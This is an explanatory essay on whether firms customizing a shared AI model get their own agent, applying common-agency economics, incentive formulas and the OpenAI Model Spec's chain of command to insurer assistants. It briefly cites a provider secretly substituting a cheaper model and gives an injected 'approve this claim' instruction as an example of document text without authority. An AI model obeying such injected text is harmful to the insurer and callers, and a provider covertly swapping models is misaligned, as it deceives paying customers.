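# Fine-tuning and customization of AI models: does each firm get its own agent, or do all share one?

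## Principals, agents and the layers of a customized AI model

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train general AI models for many users, and customizing a model means adapting it to the work of a single firm. The firm can write standing instructions for the model, train it further on the firm's own data (fine-tuning), rent a copy that serves nobody else, or download a model whose parameters are public and train that. Economists study a closely related problem called common agency, in which several parties want work from the same person and each tries to steer that person its own way.

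Two American insurers show how the problem arises with AI. Customers who phone Travelers after a car accident can report the damage to a voice assistant that runs on OpenAI's models. OpenAI (2026) reports that 85 to 90 percent of the customers who use the assistant now complete their filing through it. Travelers picked those models after extensive testing and benchmarking, according to the trade publication Carrier Management (2026). Its rival State Farm, the country's largest car and home insurer, is piloting a virtual assistant that also takes first reports of a loss. State Farm (2026) names OpenAI among its technology partners but does not say which model the pilot uses.

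Suppose both assistants ran on the same OpenAI model, and each insurer wrote its own instructions and fine-tuned the model on its own claims calls. (The fine-tuning is hypothetical. OpenAI's account of the Travelers project describes links to the insurer's claims systems and internal tools but doesn't mention further training.) Would the two insurers have two agents or share one?

### Independent and exclusive insurance agents

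In insurance, "agent" already refers to a person. To avoid confusion, State Farm's digital chief, Park (2026), added a note to *State Farm Advances AI Vision Through Collaboration with OpenAI* explaining that "AI agents" are software tools, distinct from licensed insurance agents. Human agents are the easier kind to start with.

A principal is a party that wants something done and tries to steer the agent who acts for it. An insurer is a principal, for example, and the person who sells its policies is its agent. Monitoring the seller's effort is expensive for the insurer, and *Contingent Commissions and the Management of the Independent Agency* (2016), drawing on the economists Grossman and Hart, explains commissions as a response to that expense. If the commission is on premiums, the premiums sold are the performance measure, which is what the insurer scores and pays for. The commission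 rate sets the incentive power, which is how strongly the agent's reward changes with the measure. An extra $1,000 policy brings the seller $100 at a 10 percent rate and $20 at 2 percent. A household also wants a policy that suits it and a seller who returns calls after a storm. If no commission depends on these, they are neglected attributes, meaning features of the agent's work that matter to somebody but appear in no performance measure acting on the agent. The seller may still attend to them out of conscience or concern for reputation.

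American insurers sell through two kinds of agent. Independent agents (often loosely called brokers) place business with several companies, while exclusive agents write insurance for only one (Cummins and VanDerhei, *A Note on the Relative Efficiency of Property-Liability Insurance Distribution Systems*, 1979). Independent agencies still placed 62 percent of all property and casualty insurance in the United States in 2025, according to their trade association, Big “I” (*Big ‘I’ Releases 2026 Market Share Report*, 2026).

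An insurance agent tied to one insurer is a case of exclusive agency, which has a single principal, while an independent agent who serves several is a case of common agency. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986), the standard treatment, lists insurance among the retail trades where common agency occurs. It distinguishes delegated common agency, in which several parties choose to hand decisions to the same agent, from intrinsic common agency, in which one party's decisions happen to affect several others who can each apply pressure, as when state and federal governments tax the same firm. Firms that sign up with the same AI developer choose to do so, so their common agency is delegated. Principals who decide together count as one, as a company's shareholders do when they settle the managers' pay by an agreed procedure.

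In Bernheim and Whinston's model each principal $j$ offers the agent a schedule of rewards $y^j$, which says what the agent will receive from that principal under each possible outcome. The agent looks only at the total,

$$y = \sum_j y^j,$$

and picks the action that suits it best given that total. It follows that no principal can judge its own offer alone. A 12 percent commission from one insurer is a strong inducement if the next insurer pays 5 percent, and a weak one if the next pays 15. The conflict does not depend on the principals being competitors, either. Bernheim and Whinston point out that agents who sell unrelated products still have to divide their marketing effort among them, and that many manufacturers' agents refuse to represent directly competing products at all. OpenAI has no such scruple about Travelers and State Farm.

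Exclusivity and incentive strength are separate, so a principal can have an agent to itself and still give it only weak incentives. In *Agent Discretion and the Choice of Insurance Marketing System*, Regan and Tennyson (1996) found that exclusive insurance agents received less profit-based pay than independent agents. Exclusive selling prevailed in standardized lines, where an insurer can sort its customers without the seller's judgment. Where the seller's knowledge of the customer matters, they argue, an insurer may do better with independent agents. Cummins and VanDerhei found the independent system less cost-efficient throughout 1968 to 1976. This evidence is old, but it helps explain why an insurer would want its own sales force.

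*Exclusive Dealing* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1998) studies manufacturers who forbid a retailer to carry rival goods. It concludes that such a clause will arise only if sharing the retailer creates side effects among the manufacturers that spoil their incentive contracts. The same test fits a firm considering a private copy of a model, which has to know whether sharing the model would weaken its control. Economists have formal results on how much incentives weaken when principals share an agent.

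### How developers and firms build a deployment

An assistant like the ones in the example comes out of five stages, and different parties control them.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing that the developer chooses, and in doing so picks up most of its knowledge and its habits of language.

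Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. The developer typically begins with example prompts and good answers to them, and trains the model to make those answers more probable. It then collects judgments in which a person compares two answers, and fits a reward model, a program that gives any answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. Fitting means maximizing

$$\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big),$$

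where $y^+$ is the answer that the person preferred, $y^-$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ converts the gap between the scores into a probability. Further training pushes the model toward high-scoring answers. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) draws out a consequence of this procedure. There is one score for everybody, so when the comparisons come in a single-user format the score stands for what an average user considers better, and the wishes of particular users blur into one objective. An insurer's idea of a good claims call gets into that average only by luck. The product of these two stages is the shared base, from which many customized versions start.

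Fine-tuning continues a model's training on narrower material. The customer firm supplies either example conversations or a grader, which is a program or model that scores the outputs. Usage of the term varies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts refining a model for specific tasks among the post-training techniques, and credits such techniques with a growing part of recent gains in capability. This grouping is technically fair, since developers' post-training and customers' fine-tuning use much the same methods. To analyze who steers whom, however, it helps to separate them by whether the training serves the developer's goal or the customer firm's.

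On a developer's platform, the firm chooses the training material, but the developer runs the training and decides whether to offer the service. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, quotes a notice in which OpenAI says it is winding down its self-serve fine-tuning. Existing active customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027, and after that nobody can.

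The system prompt is a block of standing instructions that the firm places before every conversation. It does not change the model's parameters (its weights). The firm also decides at this stage which databases and tools the model can access. Travelers did much of its customization this way, connecting OpenAI's models to its claims infrastructure and internal software. The developer still has some control, because its own rules outrank the firm's instructions.

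The last stage is hosting. The host, usually the developer or a cloud company, runs the model and decides which version to use, on what hardware and how fast it runs. A firm can pay for a dedicated deployment, which reserves a copy of the model or computing capacity for one customer, or it can download open weights (published parameters) and run the model itself.

| Stage | Who decides | What two insurers on one model have in common |
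|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Developer | Everything |
| Post-training | Developer | Everything |
| Fine-tuning | Firm chooses data or grader; developer sets method and limits | The starting model and the training service |
| System prompt and tools | Firm, under the developer's rules | The developer's rules |
| Hosting | Developer or cloud company; the firm itself if it runs open weights | Usually the machines and the schedule of updates |

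### The developer as agent and the model as agent

The insurers' question has no single answer because two different things can be "the agent", and they need not go together.

One agent is the developer, a company with a limited number of engineers and chips that divides its effort according to who pays. On this view OpenAI is in the same position as the independent insurance agent. Its principals include Travelers and the companies it lists among the first adopters of Frontier, its platform for AI agents in large companies, such as HP, Intuit, Oracle, State Farm, Thermo Fisher and Uber. OpenAI says it serves more than a million businesses. Each would like more work on the things it needs, and OpenAI responds to their combined demand. The developer can also shirk, as a human agent can. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes work by Saig and colleagues on a provider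 that can secretly replace a high-quality model with a cheaper one, and on payment contracts that would deter it. A firm that buys answers from a model on someone else's servers faces this risk.

The other is the model, whose behavior follows its training and instructions. Some legal scholars doubt that the theory of incentives applies fully to such a system. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses the theory to describe the problems that AI agents raise, but warns that incentive design might not work on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, insist that AI agents are fundamentally software, and prefer to limit them through software interfaces and training rather than rewards and penalties. They also observe that current computer science lacks the duty of loyalty and the conflict-of-interest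 rules that bind human agents.

These are good reasons not to picture the model as an employee working for a bonus. They matter less for the narrower sense of the terms used here. Desai and Riedl give the legal definition alongside the one in Russell and Norvig's computer-science textbook, where a rational agent picks the action it expects to maximize its performance measure. That definition doesn't require a wage. For a model, incentive power is how much its behavior shifts when training or instructions favor something.

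Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, take the idea literally and treat the language model as Bernheim and Whinston's common agent. Several objectives each add a bonus to the candidates for the next word, and the model, whose weights stay frozen, chooses probabilities $\pi$ to maximize

$$\pi \cdot Y - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

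Here $Y$ is the total of the bonuses, $\pi_0$ holds the pretrained model's probabilities, KL measures how far $\pi$ has moved from them, and $\tau$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The solution multiplies each original probability by $e^{Y/\tau}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose only one of two candidates gets a bonus. If the pretrained model gave that candidate a 10 percent chance, a bonus of about $2.2\tau$ makes the two equally likely. If it gave a 0.1 percent chance, the bonus has to be about $6.9\tau$. A candidate that started at zero stays at zero however large the bonus is.

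The principals in this model are scoring criteria whose weights a single user sets, so the results don't measure anything about rival firms. System prompts and fine-tuning also don't work in quite this way. The formula is still useful because it separates two things a firm might mean by having its own agent, which are being the only customer that adds to $Y$ and having its own starting point $\pi_0$. Firms that build on the same base share $\pi_0$, which determines how strongly each must steer the model.

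A developer continues to influence its model after a customer starts using it. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* reports a study by Phelps and Ranson, who gave models an online shopping task with competing principals and found that stronger adherence to earlier alignment training could override the immediate user's wishes. A model that serves only one insurer therefore still has two principals, the insurer and the developer that trained it, and is exclusive only in the sense that no other customer uses it.

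Customization could therefore give each insurer an exclusive model that follows its instructions and has learned from its calls. The two insurers would still share a developer, which would divide its engineers and chips among all its clients.

### Three questions for every form of customization

Firms and developers use "custom" for everything from a paragraph of instructions to a model trained over many months. The results of each form of customization depend on who sets the performance measure, which behavior that measure can change, and what is still shared with other customers.

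Travelers can measure the assistant's success by completed filings and rewrite its prompt until more callers finish, but Travelers did not choose the reward model that shaped the assistant's manner in post-training. The filing count and the reward model both affect the same phone call, and it's possible that neither accounts for a caller who would have been better off talking to a person.

A firm's authority to direct an AI assistant is separate from its ability to change what the assistant can do. An insurer's prompt can make the assistant ask for photographs of the damage, but it cannot make the underlying model better at understanding a caller beside a busy road. Fine-tuning can change more than a prompt can, though it also starts from a model with tendencies that the firm did not choose.

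Models that firms fine-tune separately can still depend on the same base model. According to OpenAI's notice on fine-tuning, a fine-tuned model keeps running only until OpenAI retires its base model. If Travelers and State Farm had each tuned the same base model, both would have to switch to another by the date OpenAI set.

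## How much incentive power a shared agent loses and an exclusive one restores

When two insurers rely on one developer, each may lose some influence by sharing it. Economists can calculate this loss for human agents with a short model of pay and effort, and the result depends heavily on what the principals can pay for. A firm that shares an agent can lose most of its incentive power or none of it. It can also pay for stronger incentives and get less work.

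### Several principals who reward the same outcome

Suppose an agent puts effort $t$ into a task at a personal cost of $ct^2/2$, so that each extra hour is harder than the last. The outcome is $t$ plus luck, which averages zero and has variance $s$. The principal sees the outcome but not the effort. It pays a fixed fee plus a rate $\beta$ on every unit of the outcome, and this rate is the incentive power of the contract. To an agent whose dislike of risk is $r$, the contract is worth

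$$\text{fee} + \beta t - \tfrac{1}{2}ct^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}rs\beta^2.$$

The last term is how much the agent would give up to make its pay certain. It contains the square of the rate because doubling the rate doubles every swing in pay, which quadruples the variance.

The agent does best by choosing $t=\beta/c$. If each unit of the outcome is worth $B$ to the principal, the principal should choose the rate that makes the two of them best off together, since it can then adjust the fee until the agent is only just willing to accept. A slightly higher rate brings extra effort with a net value of $(B-\beta)/c$ and extra risk that costs $rs\beta$. Setting the two equal gives

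$$\beta = \frac{B}{1+rcs}.$$

A risk-neutral agent would receive the full value of its work, an incentive rate of $\beta=B$. Risk aversion, noise and the agent's dislike of effort all lower that rate.

Now let $n$ insurers pay one lobbyist to get the same tax on premiums lowered. Insurer $j$ values each unit of success at $B_j$, these values add up to $B$, and each insurer sets its own rate $\beta_j$. The lobbyist responds only to the total, $\beta$. When insurer $j$ considers raising its rate, it counts its own benefit from the extra effort and the cost of the extra risk, for which it has to compensate the lobbyist through its own fee. Its best choice satisfies

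$$B_j-\beta_j = rcs\,\beta.$$

The right-hand side is the whole cost of the risk, and every insurer faces it in full. Adding up the $n$ conditions gives $B-\beta = n\,rcs\,\beta$, or

$$\beta = \frac{B}{1+n\,rcs}.$$

With $B=1$ and $rcs=0.5$, a single principal sets an incentive rate of 0.67. Two principals offer a combined rate of 0.50, and ten offer a combined rate of 0.17. If $c=1$ as well, the parties' joint gain is about 6 percent lower with two principals than with one, and about 56 percent lower with ten.

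Dixit (1997) derived the formula for $n$ principals in *Power of Incentives in Private versus Public Organizations*. According to a literature review in Bentz (1999), *Essays in the Theory of Organizational Structure*, $n$ principals who act separately get the same result as one principal whose agent is $n$ times as risk-averse. Bentz traces the two-principal case to an unpublished 1988 paper by Holmström and Milgrom. Dixit used the $n$-principal result to explain why government bureaucracies, which answer to many masters, typically work under weak incentives.

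A shared agent's incentives can weaken even when the principals want different things. The lecture notes *Incentives for Effort* (2009) consider an agent with two separate tasks and two principals, each of whom cares about only one task but can see and reward both. At $rcs=0.5$, the principal who wants the first task done offers a rate of 0.75 on it, more than the 0.67 the two would have agreed on together. The other principal sets a rate of −0.25 on the same task, which penalizes success and leaves the agent with a combined rate of 0.50. That principal gains from the penalty because an agent who does less of the first task bears less effort and risk, and will therefore accept a smaller fee.

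In the software business, this would mean Travelers paying OpenAI less whenever State Farm's assistant improved. Insurers do not normally see how a rival's assistant performs, so they could hardly write such a contract. According to the lecture notes, the rate returns to 0.67 if neither principal can tie its payments to the other's outcome, but it is difficult to keep principals apart in this way in politics. A commercial developer is in a better position than a government bureau because its customers mostly pay for what they themselves receive.

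An exclusive agent restores incentive power only for goals that are the firm's own, so dilution is also a poor reason to leave a shared agent when the outcome is common to everyone. Suppose two insurers each value the same outcome at 0.5, with $c=1$ and $rs=0.5$. If they share an agent, the total rate is 0.50, the agent's effort is 0.50, and both insurers benefit from all of it. If each hires its own agent for the same outcome, each sets a rate of $0.5/1.5$ and gets an effort of 0.33. Ten insurers who each value the outcome at 0.1 would get an effort of 0.17 from a shared agent and 0.07 from each separate one. A model's ability to understand a caller on a noisy road is an outcome of this kind, because it benefits all the firms that build voice assistants on the model.

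### Firms that reward only their own output

Two firms that use one agent for different work can still get in each other's way. Let the agent spend effort $t_1$ on the first firm and $t_2$ on the second, at a total cost of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}t_1^2+\tfrac{1}{2}t_2^2+g\,t_1t_2.$$

The number $g$ measures interference. If $g$ is positive, work for one firm makes work for the other harder, for example because the agent gets tired. If $g$ is negative, work for one firm makes work for the other easier. Each firm values a unit of its own output at 1 and pays the agent based only on that output. The random variation in one firm's output is unrelated to that in the other's.

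Given rates $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, the agent works for each firm until the marginal cost equals the rate, which means $t_1+gt_2=\beta_1$ and $t_2+gt_1=\beta_2$. Solving for the first firm's effort gives

$$t_1=\frac{\beta_1-g\beta_2}{1-g^2}.$$

The first firm's rate raises $t_1$ and the second firm's rate lowers it. When the first firm sets its rate, the agent's earnings from the second firm do not affect the choice, because at the agent's optimum they exactly offset the cost of the effort that earns them. What remains is the condition

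$$\frac{1-\beta_1}{1-g^2}=rs\beta_1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta_1=\frac{1}{1+rs(1-g^2)}.$$

Cooperating firms would choose one rate to maximize their joint gain. Equal rates produce an effort of $\beta/(1+g)$ for each firm, and the best common rate is $1/(1+rs(1+g))$. If each firm had its own agent, there would be no interference and the rate would be the usual $1/(1+rs)$. Bentz's general formulas, which also go back to Holmström and Milgrom, give the same expressions for the shared agent.

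The table below shows the results for $rs=0.5$ and $g=0.5$. The last column is the joint gain of both firms and their agent or agents, after subtracting the costs of effort and risk.

| Arrangement | Rate on each output | Effort per firm | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm has its own agent | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Shared agent, each firm rewards its own output | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Shared agent, the firms set rates together | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
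| Shared agent, each firm can reward or penalize both outputs | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

In the second row, sharing raises the rate and cuts effort by more than a quarter. The rate rises because a shared agent responds more strongly to it. If the first firm raises its rate by 0.10, a shared agent adds 0.13 to its effort for that firm, while an exclusive agent would add only 0.10. Half of the added effort, about 0.07, comes out of the work for the second firm. Each firm therefore gets more for its money by raising its rate, but both firms do this, and the shifts in effort largely cancel. Effort falls overall because each unit of work costs the agent one and a half times as much as before, since $t=\beta/(1+g)$.

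These two firms pay too much because they bid against each other for the same effort, whereas Dixit's principals pay too little because each hopes the others will cover the cost of motivating the agent. The fourth row allows negative rates again, and each firm offers 0.70 on its own output and −0.30 on its rival's. These incentives are far weaker than in the second row, but the joint gain is nearly the same.

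The gap between rate and effort widens as more firms share the agent. With ten firms and the same interference between every pair, each firm's rate rises to 0.78 while the effort it receives falls to 0.14. Someone who saw only the contracts would wrongly conclude that these firms had strong control of their agent.

When work for one firm helps the other, each firm gets more effort from a shared agent than from an exclusive one. At $g=-0.5$ the shared agent's rate is still 0.73, but each firm receives 1.45 units of effort, compared with 0.67 from its own agent. If the two tasks don't affect each other ($g=0$), the rate and the effort are both 0.67 under either arrangement.

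In the table, two exclusive agents produce a joint gain of 0.67, while a shared agent produces 0.35 when the firms act separately. The firms should therefore be willing to spend up to roughly 0.31 between them on a second agent. If it costs more than that, they do better to share one and accept the interference.

### Cheap incentives for the wrong action

Both examples assume that pay rises linearly with the outcome. In Bernheim and Whinston's *Common Agency*, reward schedules can take any shape, and the principals see the outcome but not the agent's action, which sets the probability of each outcome.

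They prove that the principals' combined payments induce whatever action the agent ends up taking at the lowest possible cost. A principal can always write an offer that cancels all the others' offers and adds whatever total it prefers, so if some cheaper total would produce the same action, any one principal could switch to it and keep the difference. In the lobbyist example with $c=1$, two insurers end up with a total rate of 0.50 and an effort of 0.50, and a single insurer that wanted that effort would also have offered 0.50.

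The trouble is in the choice of action. Write $\pi$ for the probabilities of the outcomes, $q$ for what the outcomes are worth to all $J$ principals together, and $y$ for the total payments. Bernheim and Whinston show that an equilibrium with payments $y_0$ has to maximize

$$\pi\cdot(q-y)+(J-1)\,\pi\cdot(y_0-y).$$

The first part is the principals' joint profit, which is all they would care about if they cooperated. The second part increases with any change that makes the agent cheaper to pay, and its weight grows with the number of principals. Unless the same action maximizes both parts, the principals end up with an action they would not have chosen together. If the agent decides only how hard to work, and harder work requires steeper pay, the agent works too little, because each principal in effect weighs one $J$th of the benefit against the full added cost.

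The exceptions matter more for AI than the rule does. The principals lose nothing by acting separately if the agent is indifferent to risk, if it has no preference between the possible actions, or if it would take the action they want anyway. A single principal would have no trouble motivating the agent in these cases either, so on this account common agency worsens an existing incentive problem but does not create one. The lobbyist formula is consistent with this, since at $r=0$ the rate is $B$ for any number of principals.

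Bernheim and Whinston also propose a remedy that doesn't require the principals to agree on anything. Each principal makes its offer to an intermediary who is indifferent to risk, and the intermediary then makes a single offer to the agent. The outcome is as good as if the principals had cooperated, provided they cannot deal with the agent directly.

### When firms pay for an agent of their own

In *Exclusive Dealing*, Bernheim and Whinston model two manufacturers who bid for one shop. They find that the shop sells one brand or both depending on which arrangement gives the manufacturers and the shop the largest joint profit, after subtracting what is lost to conflicting incentives. Suppose total profit would be 10 if the shop sold only brand A, 8 if it sold only brand B, and 12 if it sold both with perfect coordination. If conflicting incentives reduce the 12 to 9, the shop sells only brand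 A. Manufacturer A keeps 2, B gets nothing, and the shop takes 8. If they reduce it only to 11, the shop sells both brands, and A gets 3, B gets 1, and the shop gets 7.

The conflict arises when a shop dislikes risk and sets retail prices that the manufacturers cannot verify. A manufacturer that cuts its wholesale price leads the shop to sell more of its brand and less of the other, and it ignores the harm to its rival. If the two brands are perfect substitutes with the same production cost, variety adds nothing and the conflict is at its worst, so every equilibrium is exclusive. If demand for one product doesn't depend on the price of the other, there is no conflict and the shop carries both. There is also no conflict if the shop is indifferent to risk, because each manufacturer can sell to it at cost and collect its profit as a flat fee.

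So the test is whether work for one principal reduces what another gets. Travelers and State Farm compete for the same drivers, but a claims assistant at Travelers speaks only to people Travelers already insures. Improving it doesn't make State Farm's assistant worse unless the two share engineers or parameters. A shopping assistant that recommends car insurance to the public would be much more like the shop with two brands, because recommending one insurer means not recommending the other.

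A firm may also seek exclusivity to weaken a competitor. *Exclusive Dealing* includes a model in which a manufacturer needs several local markets to cover its costs, and a rival buys exclusivity in the first market to weaken that manufacturer in the next. Outsiders have trouble telling this motive from the desire for a more devoted agent. In 1922 an American court struck down a contract under which a Boston shop could sell only one company's dress patterns, and Bernheim and Whinston conclude that the surviving evidence cannot show which motive the company had. A bank or an insurer that asked a developer for sole use of a capability might have either motive.

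The problem can come from hidden information as well as from risk. The agent may know something that the principals don't, such as its own costs, and use that knowledge to get better terms (adverse selection). *Exclusive Dealing, Common Agency, and Multiprincipals Incentive Theory* (Martimort, 1996) studies manufacturers whose contracts with retailers are secret. Whether they prefer a common or an exclusive retailer depends on how severe the adverse selection is and on whether their brands are substitutes or complements. An AI developer knows more than its customers about what its models cost to run and where they fail, so this explanation may fit the purchase of AI services better than the one based on risk.

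A recent result instead favors sharing. *Information alliance in common agency* (Costa Lima, Moreira and colleagues, 2026) models two projects in which effort on one has no effect on the other. The agent is indifferent to risk, but the principals can't make it bear a loss when a project fails. Each project succeeds with probability $z_1$ if the agent works on it and $z_0$ if it doesn't, and the effort costs $c$. To make the agent work, a principal with its own agent must cover this cost and add a bonus of $c/(z_1-z_0)$ for success. With $z_1=0.8$, $z_0=0.4$ and $c=1$, the bonus is 2.5 and the agent expects to earn 2.0 beyond its costs.

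If two principals hire the same agent and tell each other nothing, they pay exactly what they would pay separate agents. If they share their results, they can lower the expected payment by paying the bonus only when both projects succeed. With the same numbers, the bonus is then about 2.08 per project, and the agent's expected surplus drops from 2.0 to 1.33. A smaller expected payment is enough to motivate the agent because slacking on one project now puts the bonus on both at risk. Sharing results doesn't help principals who have separate agents.

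Costa Lima and colleagues also show that each principal will choose to disclose its results without any agreement, as long as the other uses them in the way best for both. But when the chance of success is below one half even with effort, there is another equilibrium in which each principal pays for its own success only when the other's project fails, and both pay more than they would with separate agents. The advantage of a shared agent also shrinks if the two efforts interfere, and disappears if they interfere too much. Two rival insurers who wanted to use this result would have to show each other how well their assistants perform. Competition authorities might object, since sharing this information gives the firms the same profits as a merger would.

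### What stands in for risk aversion in AI

This theory is about people and the companies they run. Most of the losses in it come from the agent's dislike of risk, but a language model has no income that could rise or fall. It also cannot be compensated with a fixed fee or turn down the job. The natural starting point is therefore to set $r=0$ in the formulas. When the principals reward a common outcome, the dilution then disappears, and the total rate is $B$ however many principals there are.

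The penalty $\tau$ in Chen and colleagues' formula discourages a model from moving away from its pretrained probabilities, so it plays the role of $c$, the cost of effort, rather than $r$. A high $c$ weakens a principal's influence whether or not other principals are present. Without risk aversion, it causes no extra loss from sharing.

Interference still lowers effort when $r=0$. With $g=0.5$, the rate is 1 under every arrangement, but each firm gets an effort of 0.67 from a shared agent and 1.00 from its own. Cooperation between the firms would not help, because they would choose the same rate and get the same 0.67. The shortfall is technical, and only separating the work removes it.

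In a language model, the interference would come from shared weights. Training a model to be brisk for one customer may also make it brisk for another who wanted patience, because both behaviors depend on the same parameters. Hiring a second salesman means paying a second salary, but a model can be copied, and each firm can train its own copy without affecting the others. The copies need chips to run on, so by the reasoning in the table, a private copy is worth having if the interference it removes costs the firm more than the chips do.

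None of these economists measured $g$ for a language model, so its size and even its sign are open questions here. It probably differs between pairs of goals. Practice on one insurer's accident calls might well improve a model's handling of another's, in which case each firm would lose something by training separately. A firm's own copy also keeps whatever compromise between briskness and patience the developer chose in post-training.

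The developer as a company is closer to the agent in the economists' models, but risk aversion is a doubtful assumption for it as well. Its managers may be cautious, but a developer with a million business customers hardly notices bad luck at one of them. What it does have is a limited number of engineers and chips. Suppose it has 1,000 engineers and divides them among its customers, with diminishing returns to the work for each, so that $t_i$ engineers on customer $i$ bring in $\beta_i\ln t_i$. It then does best to give each customer a share of engineers equal to that customer's share of the total rate,

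$$t_i = 1000\cdot\frac{\beta_i}{\sum_j\beta_j}.$$

One of a hundred equal customers gets 10 engineers. If that customer alone doubles its rate, it gets nearly 20, and each of the others loses a little. If all hundred double their rates, each still gets 10 engineers but pays more. In the earlier models, higher rates from every firm would have made the agent work more, but here the total is fixed, so one firm can gain only at the others' expense. Firms in this position are likely to set their rates too high in competing for the developer's attention, like the two firms in the table whose combined rate was too high.

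A developer can expand the budget over time by spending its customers' payments on more engineers and chips. In the meantime, a firm with a private copy of the model still waits behind larger customers for a bug fix, a new feature or a better base model. Having its own copy may even make matters worse for the firm if engineers have to maintain it separately.

The developer might also be the intermediary in Bernheim and Whinston's remedy, since it collects money from many firms and it alone carries out the post-training. If those payments reflected everything the firms cared about, the theory would predict a shared base as good as one the customers would have designed together, though that would still be a compromise and not what Travelers would choose for itself. But developers typically charge by the amount of text a model processes, so a firm's bill doesn't show whether its callers were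 treated well. The remedy also requires that the principals have no direct dealings with the agent, but every customer firm that writes a system prompt instructs the model directly.

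## System prompts and the developer rules that outrank them

A system prompt is the quickest way to customize a model, since a firm can write one in an afternoon and change it the next day. Each prompt applies only to the firm's own conversations, so Travelers' wording cannot affect State Farm's assistant even if both run on the same model. The firm shares control of those conversations with the developer, whose rules rank above the prompt, and with the caller, whose requests rank below it.

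### How a block of text steers a model

The firm's software sends the model a list of messages. In the Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) describes the format. Every message carries a role, which marks its source and determines how much authority it has. The firm's instructions normally come first, followed by the caller's words, the model's earlier replies and the results of any database lookups. The model reads all of this as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each possible next token $x$ a probability

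$$\pi_0(x \mid s, u),$$

where $s$ is the system prompt and $u$ is the conversation so far. Two insurers on one model share the function $\pi_0$ and fill in different text for $s$. The weights stay as they were, so if Travelers deletes a sentence from its prompt, the sentence has no effect on the next call.

Models follow system prompts because their developer trained them to. A model that has only been pretrained would treat an instruction as the start of a document and continue it with likely text. OpenAI trains its models further on inputs formatted as conversations, and trains them to follow the Model Spec, which ranks the roles by authority. Following a system prompt is therefore a learned tendency, and the customer firm does not control how strong it is.

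OpenAI also uses system prompts to adjust its models. According to its *Model Release Notes*, it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in January 2026 by updating the system prompt for the model's personality. In May 2025 it improved GPT-4o's system instructions so that the model would call the image generator when a user wanted a picture.

The Model Spec uses "developer" to mean the customer firm and "system message" to mean text that OpenAI adds, so a firm's system prompt is, confusingly, a developer message. OpenAI may also insert a system message, and the firm may not know what it contains or even that it exists. Travelers may therefore not have seen all of its assistant's instructions.

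### The order of authority

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec assigns every instruction to one of five levels, and higher-level instructions override conflicting lower-level ones.

| Level | Who writes the instructions | What a customer firm can change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI | Nothing | No help with biological weapons; no language that fosters emotional reliance on the assistant |
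| System | OpenAI | Nothing | Rules that vary with the product or the user's age |
| Developer | The customer firm, with some defaults from OpenAI | Its own instructions, and OpenAI's defaults if it overrides them explicitly | A claims assistant asks for photographs of the damage |
| User | The caller, with some defaults from OpenAI | OpenAI's defaults, if it overrides them explicitly | A caller asks for a shorter answer |
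| Guideline | OpenAI | Anything, explicitly or through context | The assistant avoids swearing |

Instructions in quoted text, uploaded files and tool output have no authority by default. If a repair shop hid the sentence "approve this claim" in an estimate, the assistant should treat it as information about the document. When two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one takes precedence.

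OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the new version, which rests on five values. The foundation is faithfulness to what people intend, and the others are limiting harm, being honest and open, helping people decide for themselves, and care. The revision kept the chain of command in updated form. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, customer firms direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within what remains. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

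Two of the changes give firms more room to customize. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew most of its detailed style guidance. OpenAI also moved the rule about limiting and reporting side effects to the user level. Under the 2025 definitions, a firm can override user-level rules by explicit instruction, so an insurer could presumably tell an assistant to update a customer's file without announcing each change.

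An electronics shop might run a chatbot on an OpenAI model, with a prompt that tells the model to recommend only products the shop stocks. If a customer asks whether a competitor's headphones are better, the shop's instruction outranks the customer's request, and no root rule obliges the model to advertise a rival, so it should keep to the shop's range however often the customer asks. If the prompt doesn't mention competitors, OpenAI's default is to treat questions objectively. Infobae notes that a firm may explicitly ask for a particular point of view, but that the model should not adopt one just because it guesses somebody would like to hear it. A prompt that told the model to invent a fire hazard in the competitor's headphones would probably fail, because OpenAI does not allow its models to be used for manipulation.

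OpenAI gives two reasons for leaving firms this much latitude. It wants its models to serve many purposes, and it expects firms that restrict their users too much to lose out in an open market. The second reason fits the headphone shop, whose customers can go to another website, better than it fits Travelers, because a driver who has just had an accident cannot take the claim to another insurer.

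Anthropic trains its Claude models on a comparable document, *Claude's Constitution*, which it calls the final authority on its vision for Claude. Anthropic gives the most trust to itself, then to the customer firm, which it calls the operator, and then to the user. The order is less strict than OpenAI's because users keep some protections that an operator cannot remove. For example, an operator may limit Claude to insurance claims but may not turn it against its users. The constitution covers the models that Anthropic offers generally, and some of its specialized models do not fully fit it.

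In Bernheim and Whinston's model of common agency, the principals' rewards add up to one total, so a principal that cares enough can outbid the others. Under a ranking, a customer firm cannot override a root rule, even by writing its instruction in capitals or paying for a million calls. When the firm's goal conflicts with a root rule, the firm is meant to have no incentive power, and when the firm's goal conflicts with a caller's wish, the caller is meant to have none. When nothing conflicts, each party can get everything it asked for, and sharing the agent doesn't reduce anyone's influence.

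### Keeping to instructions under pressure

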